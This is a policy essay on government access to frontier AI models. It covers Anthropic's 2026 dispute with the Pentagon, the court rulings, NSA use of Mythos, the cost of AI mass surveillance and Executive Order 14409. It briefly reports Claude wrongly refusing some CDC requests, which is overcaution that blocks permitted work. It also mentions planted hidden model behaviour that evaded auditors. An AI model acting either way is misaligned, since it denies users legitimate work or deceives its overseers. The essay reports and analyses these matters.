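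Aschenbrenner's main reason is that superintelligence would be a weapon at least as important as the nuclear bomb, and democracies put such weapons under elected governments. He writes that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, while the special arrangements AI companies made to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also thinks no private company could stop China from stealing its model weights without help from the intelligence agencies, which would vet researchers and monitor them constantly. He adds that competing companies might neglect safety to stay ahead, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to slow down.

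His political predictions have so far been less accurate than his technological ones. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) questioned the assumptions behind predictions of AGI by 2027 soon after the essay appeared. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions against events up to 21 May 2026, judges most of those about technology and infrastructure to be correct or on course. But by then the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create the project. He could still be right, since some of his deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028.

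Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with much uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have a reason to examine one another's models and expose wrongdoing, and they need to sell their best models widely, but a single project would have neither incentive. The government could require the project to let other companies sell its models, but could later drop the requirement. Forethought also argues that, because there is only one president, the government would be more closely involved in one project than in each of several.

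A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would also attract more determined spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, leaving things as they are is dangerous too. By then, a commission that advises Congress on China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, but *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that the existing checks and balances were not designed for such an undertaking.

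Aschenbrenner recognised this problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. But to keep the model weights from spies, the project would also have to keep most of its work from journalists, outside researchers and all but a few members of Congress. He relies on courts and laws to restrain the project, but courts can't enforce laws against conduct they don't know about. The project would also let intelligence agencies closely observe how the companies train their models, with fewer competitors and independent experts to notice if someone misused that access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of a government-run project.

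Patel objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because a bomb does one thing and AI has thousands of uses. He compares it instead to industrialisation, which also produced terrible new weapons. Free countries responded by restricting those weapons rather than putting every factory under army control. He wants bans on specific harmful uses, including some by the government. Aschenbrenner would answer that rules take years to write and that superintelligence might arrive within months of the first convincing warning. Patel's approach may come too late if development is that fast, but if it is slower, a government project would concentrate power before the emergency it was meant for had arrived.

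### Companies that nobody elected

Even without a government project, a state may want access to models to keep private companies from becoming too powerful. AI founders have worried for years about one another gaining too much power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) describes a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever opposed a structure for OpenAI that would have allowed Elon Musk to "become a dictator". *Leviathan Waking* compares AI to a drug industry without a regulator, in which a company finds a cancer drug that is lethal at a slightly higher dose and decides on its own which patients may have it.

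The argument became more concrete in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not accountable to voters. Thompson argues that Congress and the president should decide what the military may do, because Congress passes the laws and the president commands the military. He also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, on the problem of who would decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive" during an operation. A contract cannot settle every case in advance, and a company that interprets its own limits makes military decisions but cannot be voted out.

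Wiblin rejects the charge that Anthropic's position was undemocratic, which he summarizes as the view that a private company should not tell an elected government what to do with military technology. The company was deciding what to sell, and the government could buy from someone else. Patel says that as defense secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms, because an army cannot rely on a supplier who might cut it off. He accepts that the government had a right to reject the deal, but not that the company had a duty to help. A company's refusal comes close to a veto only if no competitor has a comparable model.

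The kind of access the government wants also matters. By testing a model before its release, the government can find out what a company has built, warn the public and perhaps propose a law. Such testing is a check on the company, and a civilian body can do it. Permission to use the model for any lawful purpose adds to the government's own power but gives it no information about the company. Thompson's argument about democracy therefore supports inspection at least as strongly as it supports unrestricted use by the NSA.

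His argument is also weaker for intelligence agencies than for the rest of government, because voters cannot judge a programme they do not know about. Thompson admits that the NSA has been aggressive and creative in deciding what the law allows. Patel cites a law that let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The NSA took this to cover the records of practically every phone call in America, with a secret court's approval, and most Americans learned of it only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

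Thompson would address surveillance with new laws and stronger oversight. In Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary, Nguyen also wants Congress, rather than the executive alone, to define which domestic surveillance is unlawful. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. He reports growing doubt that parts of the Trump administration would feel bound by rules Congress sets. If they do not feel bound, a company's own limits may be one of the few restraints left, even if the company has a weak claim to set them.

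Thompson calls his second argument more "basic and brutal". He predicts that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei says, no state will tolerate a company that controls it independently, and the United States will either subdue Anthropic or destroy it. Gruber (2026) read this as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel read it as an argument for fascism. The prediction is plausible because governments do not usually let others build forces that rival their own. But it would be just as plausible if the government were a dictatorship, so it does not show that the government ought to win.

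### Access as a reward or a punishment

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the government has more power over AI companies than most people realised. It approves the power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law, and has contracts with the chip and cloud companies that AI companies depend on. It could quietly use those contracts to require suppliers to avoid an AI company that had displeased it. The government acted openly against Anthropic, declaring it a supply-chain risk. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the fact that officials would even consider this is probably reason enough to repeal the law that allows it. It also suggests that other companies kept quiet for fear of being next.

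A government that stops buying from a company also harms itself, because it loses the product. Trying to stop others from dealing with the company is a much stronger threat, because nearly all of the harm falls on them. It can also influence companies that have never had a government contract.

Officials can use access rights to reward firms more discreetly. Suppose the government may test each new model for up to 30 days before approving it. If it takes five days over one company's model and 30 over a rival's, the first company gets a 25-day lead, and officials can say the rival's model was harder to test. A company that wants quick approval might then soften its contract terms without being asked. Such favoritism is harder to prove than favoritism through a public designation, and it may be more common if this kind of testing becomes routine.

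The government can also use its buying power to shape models openly. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) describe how federal officials have tried to influence the values in commercial models through executive orders, procurement rules, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. They argue that regulating the documents in which companies set out their models' values runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A company can challenge such an order in court because it knows about it, but nobody can challenge a hidden loyalty until someone has found it. Pressure that a company gives in to privately is an intermediate case, because the company knows about it but the public may not.

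Patel concludes that an AI regulator would be dangerous, because terms such as "autonomy risk" are vague enough to use against a model that refuses an illegal order or criticises the president's tariffs. But he concedes that he has no better design, and that companies may not spend money on safety unless their competitors must do so too. In his examples, the government pressured Anthropic with laws that it stretched to fit one company. These examples also support the view that published rules with fixed deadlines for every company would leave officials less room for favouritism than private agreements do.

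### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Surveillance is the clearest example of how a model could increase an agency's power over the public. Thompson supports the government's position but is deeply uncomfortable with surveillance. He observes that many supposed safeguards really came from the effort surveillance took, much of which AI removes.

Suppose that an agency wants a model to read one day's messages from 100 million people. Assume that each person sends 50 messages of about 20 words, that 20 words come to 30 tokens, and that the agency adds 500 tokens of instructions per person. The model then has to read:

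100,000,000 × (50 × 30 + 500) = 200,000,000,000 tokens

Patel put the price of a fairly good open model in March 2026 at 10 cents per million input tokens. At that price the job costs $20,000 a day, plus a small amount for the model's short verdict on each person. A model 50 times as expensive would cost $1 million a day, which a large intelligence agency could still afford.

The messages contain 100 billion words. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for seven hours gets through 105,000, so the agency would need about 950,000 analysts to read them all in a day. At an assumed $300 a day each, they would cost about $286 million a day, roughly 14,000 times as much as the cheap model. No agency would hire that many people. Without the model, it would search for keywords and read a tiny fraction of the messages. The important change for the public is that the model would mostly read messages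 that nobody reads now.

Video costs much more. Patel assumes 100 million cameras in America, one frame every ten seconds and 1,000 tokens per frame. Each camera produces 8,640 frames a day, which cost 86 cents to process. Processing the footage from all the cameras would cost about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. He expects the price of a given level of ability to keep falling tenfold every year, which would bring the cost to about $300 million after two years. If prices only halved each year, the cost after two years would still be nearly $8 billion.

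If one chip running a small model can process 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day, the agency would need about 230 such chips to read the messages and a million to watch the cameras. A shortage of chips on classified networks might therefore prevent the agency from watching every camera, but probably not from reading every message.

Errors are a more serious obstacle if the agency is looking for something rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million people are planning attacks. The model recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

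- real targets flagged: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 99,999,000 = 999,990
- chance that a flagged person is a real target: 900 ÷ 1,000,890 ≈ 0.09 per cent

Only about one flagged person in 1,100 is a real target. If each check takes ten minutes, one day's flags would occupy nearly 24,000 analysts for a full day. The agency could have a second model check the flags. If that model also had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first model's, the number of innocent people flagged would fall to about 10,000. But both models may misunderstand the same joke, novel or song lyric, so the real improvement would be smaller.

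The arithmetic protects political opponents much less, because they are far more numerous than terrorists. If 10 million of the 100 million people criticise the government in their messages, the same model would correctly flag 9 million of them and wrongly flag 900,000 others, so about 91 per cent of the flags would be right. A government that wanted to frighten its critics might not care about the mistakes, which might even help it by making people more careful about what they wrote.

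The agency would still have to obtain the messages. Investigators generally need a court's approval to read an American's emails or listen to their calls, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. Patel goes too far in saying that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, and that the government can read it in bulk without a warrant. End-to-end encryption also prevents the company that carries the messages from reading them. The NSA has much more freedom to collect foreigners' messages abroad, so it could come closer to this example there without breaking American law.

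In a statement that Thompson quotes, Amodei raises the concern that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a model could combine them into a picture of a person's life, and could do so for everyone. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that experts were particularly worried about AI combined with the Trump administration's large collections of personal data. If the government already has the data lawfully, one of the main remaining limits was the cost of analysing it, which is disappearing.

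### Who gains from each form of access

An agency's power over the public and its independence from the company do not always increase together. The table gives the likely effects if everyone keeps to the agreement.

| Form of access | Who gains | Who loses or takes a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | The agency works faster; the company gets income and can close the account | The agency, if it comes to rely on a service that the company can withdraw |
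| Use with reduced safeguards | The agency's staff, who meet fewer refusals | People whom a dishonest employee might target |
| A copy on a classified network | The agency, which can keep its questions secret; the company, if switching to a rival is difficult | The public and often the company, which cannot see how the agency uses the model |
| Testing before release | The agency, which learns early what the model can do; the public, if the company fixes the dangers | The company, if testing delays it; owners of systems that the agency learns to attack |
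| A view of training data and research | The government, which can check the company's claims | The company, whose secrets more people now know |
| Possession of the weights | The agency, which no longer needs the company's consent | The public, which loses the company as a possible objector; the company, if the weights leak |
| A say in training | Whoever has the say | Other users, especially if they do not know about it |

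Dependence is greatest when an agency has reorganised its work around a model that it cannot replace or maintain. The supplier then has influence even if it never threatens to leave, because it can raise prices or decide which features to build. Patel compares this to an army that relies on SpaceX's Starlink satellites while Elon Musk reserves the right to cancel the contract over a war that Congress has not authorised. The army could not safely plan around that condition, even if it sounds reasonable. Nguyen says the government's answer is to hire several competing suppliers and forbid them to disable a model without government approval.

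If an agency had a model's weights, the company could no longer switch off the agency's copy. But the copy would fall behind as the company released better models, and the agency would need the company's cooperation again to get the next one. Patel also expects companies to become less dependent on the government. Once AI is part of nearly every product, a technology company that had to choose between a small Pentagon contract and its AI supplier might give up the contract.

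The agency's need for any particular company also varies with the task. It may need the best model to find unknown flaws in a foreign network, and only one or two companies may have such a model. It needs only a competent model to summarise messages or camera footage. Patel expects that by 2028 open models will match the leading models of early 2027 at this work. A company's refusal would then do little to prevent mass surveillance, because the agency could use an open model instead.

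## The dispute over limits on use, from January 2026

The Defense Department did not object to Anthropic's limits on Claude until autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting the model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. The department told Anthropic to remove its limits and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. Neither side disputed these facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

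The two limits did not restrict most of an intelligence agency's foreign work. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put a clause allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a rule meant for all suppliers.

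From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei opposed letting Claude control weapons by itself because he thought it was not yet reliable enough. On surveillance, he mainly objected that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, but he also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

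Michael gave a more critical account of the talks. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say in operations beyond the limits, but offering exceptions by phone does give a company a say in the cases where it matters most.

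On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military cannot do without it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

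### What the designation bars

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave some of them six months to phase the products out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It relied on two laws, known by their section numbers, 3252 and 4713, that let the department exclude suppliers who might endanger its computer systems.

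| Measure | What it barred | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Lin ruled that agencies acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between Anthropic and companies that supply the military | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's products in the department's national security systems | Lin set it aside |
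| Designation under section 4713 | Anthropic's products in the department's systems and in contractors' work for it | In force after a federal appeals court upheld it |

A firm that writes targeting software for the department is therefore barred from using Claude to write it. It is less clear whether the firm may use Claude for its accounting, because the ban covers products used "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* predicts that some contractors will stop using Anthropic's products entirely rather than work out what that phrase means. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again but are not required to.

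The measures threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of its own government contracts. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### What other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break. The parts it published allow use for all lawful purposes but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data the government has bought. The agreement does not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies.

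OpenAI's limit on weapons follows the government's rules, while Anthropic's would have applied regardless of what those rules allowed. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the department cannot loosen the limit by changing its policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

Less is public about xAI and Google. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the Defense Department's any-lawful-use standard for classified systems. In April The Information reported that Google's classified agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly included a statement that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which is considerably weaker than a ban on those uses. It also reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful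 operations. The accounts of both deals concerned the department in general and did not describe separate terms for the NSA.

### Contract limits and technical limits

A contract limit is a promise by the customer and does not change the software. Suppose an analyst asks a model for the names and home addresses of everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. If only the contract forbids this, the model may well produce the list. The company can then complain, end the contract or sue, but only if it finds out. A technical limit, such as a trained refusal or a classifier, acts when the analyst makes the request, whether or not anyone at the company is watching.

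A technical limit can only respond to the information the model receives. If an analyst uploads a table of phone numbers and locations, the model cannot determine whether the phones belong to Americans or whether a judge has issued a warrant. Similarly, a model that labels vehicles in drone footage cannot determine whether a person will check its labels before someone fires a missile. Anthropic's two limits depend largely on facts outside the conversation, so they are easier to write into a contract than to train into a model.

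According to Lin, Anthropic's limits on the department were "purely contractual", and the company could not enforce them through technical means. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Claude also has trained refusals, which caused trouble at least once. In 2025 it refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly because it showed that limits inside a model could stop official work.

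### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California against the broader set of measures and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, against the designation under section 4713. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in California while that case continued. Her order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed, but both sides then agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

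On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military supplies in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the break with Anthropic.

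In the California case, the government kept changing its account of the danger. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" and said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. On 17 March he told the court that interference with an operation was reasonably likely. A week later he wrote only about the risks of new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers said that Anthropic's real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

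The remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. This is technically reasonable, because researchers have planted hidden behaviour that trained auditors failed to find, and the department's tests before deployment could miss it too. But the same risk applies to every company that supplies a model, and the department offered no evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do this than OpenAI or Google.

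Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The department had also skipped its own safeguards:

- Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
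- The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his letters discussed none.
- Anthropic had no chance to answer before the measures took effect.

On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. She concluded that the government had breached the First Amendment by trying to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. She later made her ban on the measures permanent. There had been no further action in that case by October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

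The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Section 4713 is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a model when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motive. He cited Claude's past refusals and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

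This contradicts Lin less than it seems to. Anthropic cannot change a copy that the department already runs, but it trains the next version and could train it to refuse uses that the contract prohibits. The department would still decide whether to install that version. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, so the majority relied on training and possible updates.

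The ruling covers too many companies. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers on the department's system, which gives it more direct technical control than Anthropic had. Under the majority's reading of the law, a defense secretary could apparently designate OpenAI too, largely at his own discretion. National Law Review's lawyers suggest that even a software firm able to cut off customers who don't pay might qualify for designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats.

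The courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. Katsas found no causal connection between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation, since the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. He attributed the designation entirely to the refusal of a contract term. Yet Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal was probably the main reason for ending the relationship, but the memorandum makes it hard to believe that publicity played no part in the punishment.

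Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former security officials, including the former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request. In their brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it. They also warned that developers would be less willing to build in safeguards if the department could punish them for ones it disliked.

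The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

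Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on television on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a longer list than the two limits over which the talks had failed. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said only that it was not doing so for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do.

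### Mythos Preview at the NSA

In April, Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos Preview. The NSA is part of the department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and limited access to about 40 organisations, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how the government might use the model.

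Lin had suspended one designation by then, but the other was in force. In early March the department's chief information officer had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which left them until about the start of September. An NSA team could therefore have kept using an old version of Claude until then without breaking the order, but it is much harder to see how the order allowed the agency to adopt a new model from the same company.

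Michael answered in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair security flaws, and that the whole government was handling it. That makes sense if the department's real objection was to Anthropic's terms, because searching networks for flaws involves neither of the disputed uses. But a department that feared sabotage would have little reason to make this exception, since giving the NSA a model that overlooked certain flaws would be a very effective way for a company to harm the United States. Lin said the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a supposed saboteur on such projects.

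The first reports did not establish whether the NSA ran Mythos on its own classified machines or reached it through Anthropic's, which would determine whether the company could see the agency's requests. They also did not establish which contract applied or whether the agency's version refused fewer requests than other users' versions. The officials who later described the NSA's experiments to The New York Times spoke of looking for weaknesses in foreign networks, but did not say the agency had used Mythos to break into them.

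### The contract reported in May

By May the White House was arranging a more permanent agreement. The Decoder, relaying The New York Times, reported that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, had personally approved a contract under which Anthropic would keep supplying the NSA. The contract reportedly omitted the "any lawful use" clause over which the earlier talks had collapsed, and would instead bar the model from processing Americans' data. The White House wanted to use it as a template for agreements with other companies.

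Classified networks were short of newer chips, and Mythos did not need them, which helps explain the concession. A business short of chips would rent them from a cloud company, but an agency can process secret material only on cleared machines, which take time to buy and install. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, though Congress still had to grant the money. Anthropic's advantage was therefore likely to be temporary.

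The parties were still finalising the contract when the newspaper described it, and it is unclear whether they signed it. Lin wrote in August that the government was still discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos. Parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, in June, so the agency had some arrangement with the company by then, but this does not show the terms.

As reported, the clause is in one respect stricter than the limit Anthropic had wanted from the Pentagon. It bans processing Americans' data, whereas a ban on mass surveillance would still let the government examine one American's messages. Taken literally, the clause would be very hard to obey, because the NSA's foreign collection includes Americans' messages and messages rarely include the nationality of the people in them.

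A filter could remove such messages before the model reads them, but it would make mistakes. Suppose the NSA feeds the model 10 million intercepted messages, and 2 per cent of them involve Americans. If the filter catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others:

- Americans' messages that reach the model: 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000
- foreign messages lost: 0.01 × 9,800,000 = 98,000

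A workable contract would have to specify whether those 2,000 count as a breach. It might forbid only deliberate use, as OpenAI's does, but then somebody would have to judge what the analyst intended.

Because Anthropic cannot see the network, someone with clearance, such as the agency's inspector general or a company engineer allowed inside, would have to check compliance from records of what the model processed. If the NSA's version of Mythos kept risk scores similar to Claude Gov's, they might help the inspector decide which prompts to read first. The inspector could also draw prompts at random. If one prompt in a thousand broke the rule, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one in a million did, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent. Random checks would probably expose a mass programme but would almost certainly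 miss an employee who looked up a former partner.

The inspector would also need to know that the records were complete. Software can give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that deleting or changing an old entry alters every later code. Anthropic could regularly receive the latest code without learning anything about the prompts, and a cleared inspector could later compare it with the agency's records to detect tampering. This check would not detect a second copy of the model that kept no records. If Anthropic learned of a breach, it would still need the government's approval to turn the model off, because a presidential directive in June forbade suppliers to disable models without it.

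### Who decides what is lawful

The department argues that elected leaders, not companies, should decide what the military may do. An any-lawful-use clause also gives every supplier the same rule, so commanders don't have to remember which models are restricted for which missions. The department also denied wanting the uses Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

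If so, the department could have accepted both limits without changing its plans. Its best reply is that the limits are vaguely worded. Nobody has settled how many people a programme must cover before it counts as "mass" surveillance, and a supplier that interprets the term differently could object in the middle of an operation. But Parnell's assurance is vague too, because much of what ordinary people would call mass surveillance, such as buying the location records of millions of phones and having a model search them, is not clearly illegal.

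The executive's own lawyers also often decide, in secret, what "lawful" means. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders that Congress had required. Justice Department lawyers wrote classified opinions that this was legal. In 2004 their successors decided that part of the programme was illegal, and the White House changed it. The public learned of the programme only at the end of 2005. Throughout that period, a company with an any-lawful-use contract would have been bound by opinions it had never seen.

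A specific ban, such as the one on Americans' data, still applies if the government's lawyers reinterpret the law. An agency willing to interpret a statute loosely might do the same with a contract, and its supplier might never know. But the ban would give the agency's staff a clear rule to cite, and the agency would have to ask the company for an amendment to remove it. A government can also accept such a rule without handing military decisions to a company. If the report of the May contract is right, the elected administration chose a limit stricter than the law for its largest surveillance agency and wanted other companies to sign the same terms.

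## The two presidential directives of June 2026

While the Defense Department and Anthropic were fighting in court, President Trump signed two directives that concern every frontier AI company. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government their models that are best at hacking before any outside customer gets them. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of 5 June, instructs the security agencies on how to buy, adapt and control AI. Congress did not vote on either directive, and a later president can revoke both, as Trump revoked Biden's.

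### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) covers access to frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and work with developers to design a voluntary framework for early access. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

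Under the order, the NSA director largely controls which models the procedure covers, but the wording leaves unclear exactly what the director decides. Right after the instruction to set a threshold, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director, who must consult CISA and several White House officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model exceeds it. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes it to mean the finding about each model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reads it the same way and stresses that an intelligence agency has the final say, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

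A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before its general release, so the public launch may come later. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

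The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use matter most for an intelligence agency, because they could let the NSA test a model but forbid the agency from using it to search foreign networks. The order leaves the details to the framework. The White House finished the framework by the deadline but declined to publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

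The order also does not define "access", so the government might only send questions to the model, or it might receive the weights. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. If a company's secrets leaked, the company could not sue the government for breaking the order, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights. It would have to sue under a signed agreement or another law, such as trade secret law.

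Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president gave up little by including this limit. As Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues, he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order cites none. The limit also applies only to "this section", so the government can still use other laws against a company that releases a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

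### One model, day by day

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model called Heron and wants to give its first outside customers access on 1 May. On 8 March it asks the government whether Heron counts as a covered frontier model, though it is not required to. The company may not know the threshold, because it is classified and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate".

The NSA tests Heron for the next two weeks. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a hospital's network, and the threshold is 60. Heron completes 71. Luck could decide the result for a model nearer the threshold. One that succeeded at such tasks 57 per cent of the time would score 60 or more in about three tests out of ten. Unless the company's own cleared staff run Heron for the test, the government will have used the model before the 30 days begin. The order sets no limit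 on how long this stage can last.

On 24 March the NSA director designates Heron. If the company disagrees, it has no obvious way to challenge the designation. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order contains no public procedure for designating individual models or for appeals.

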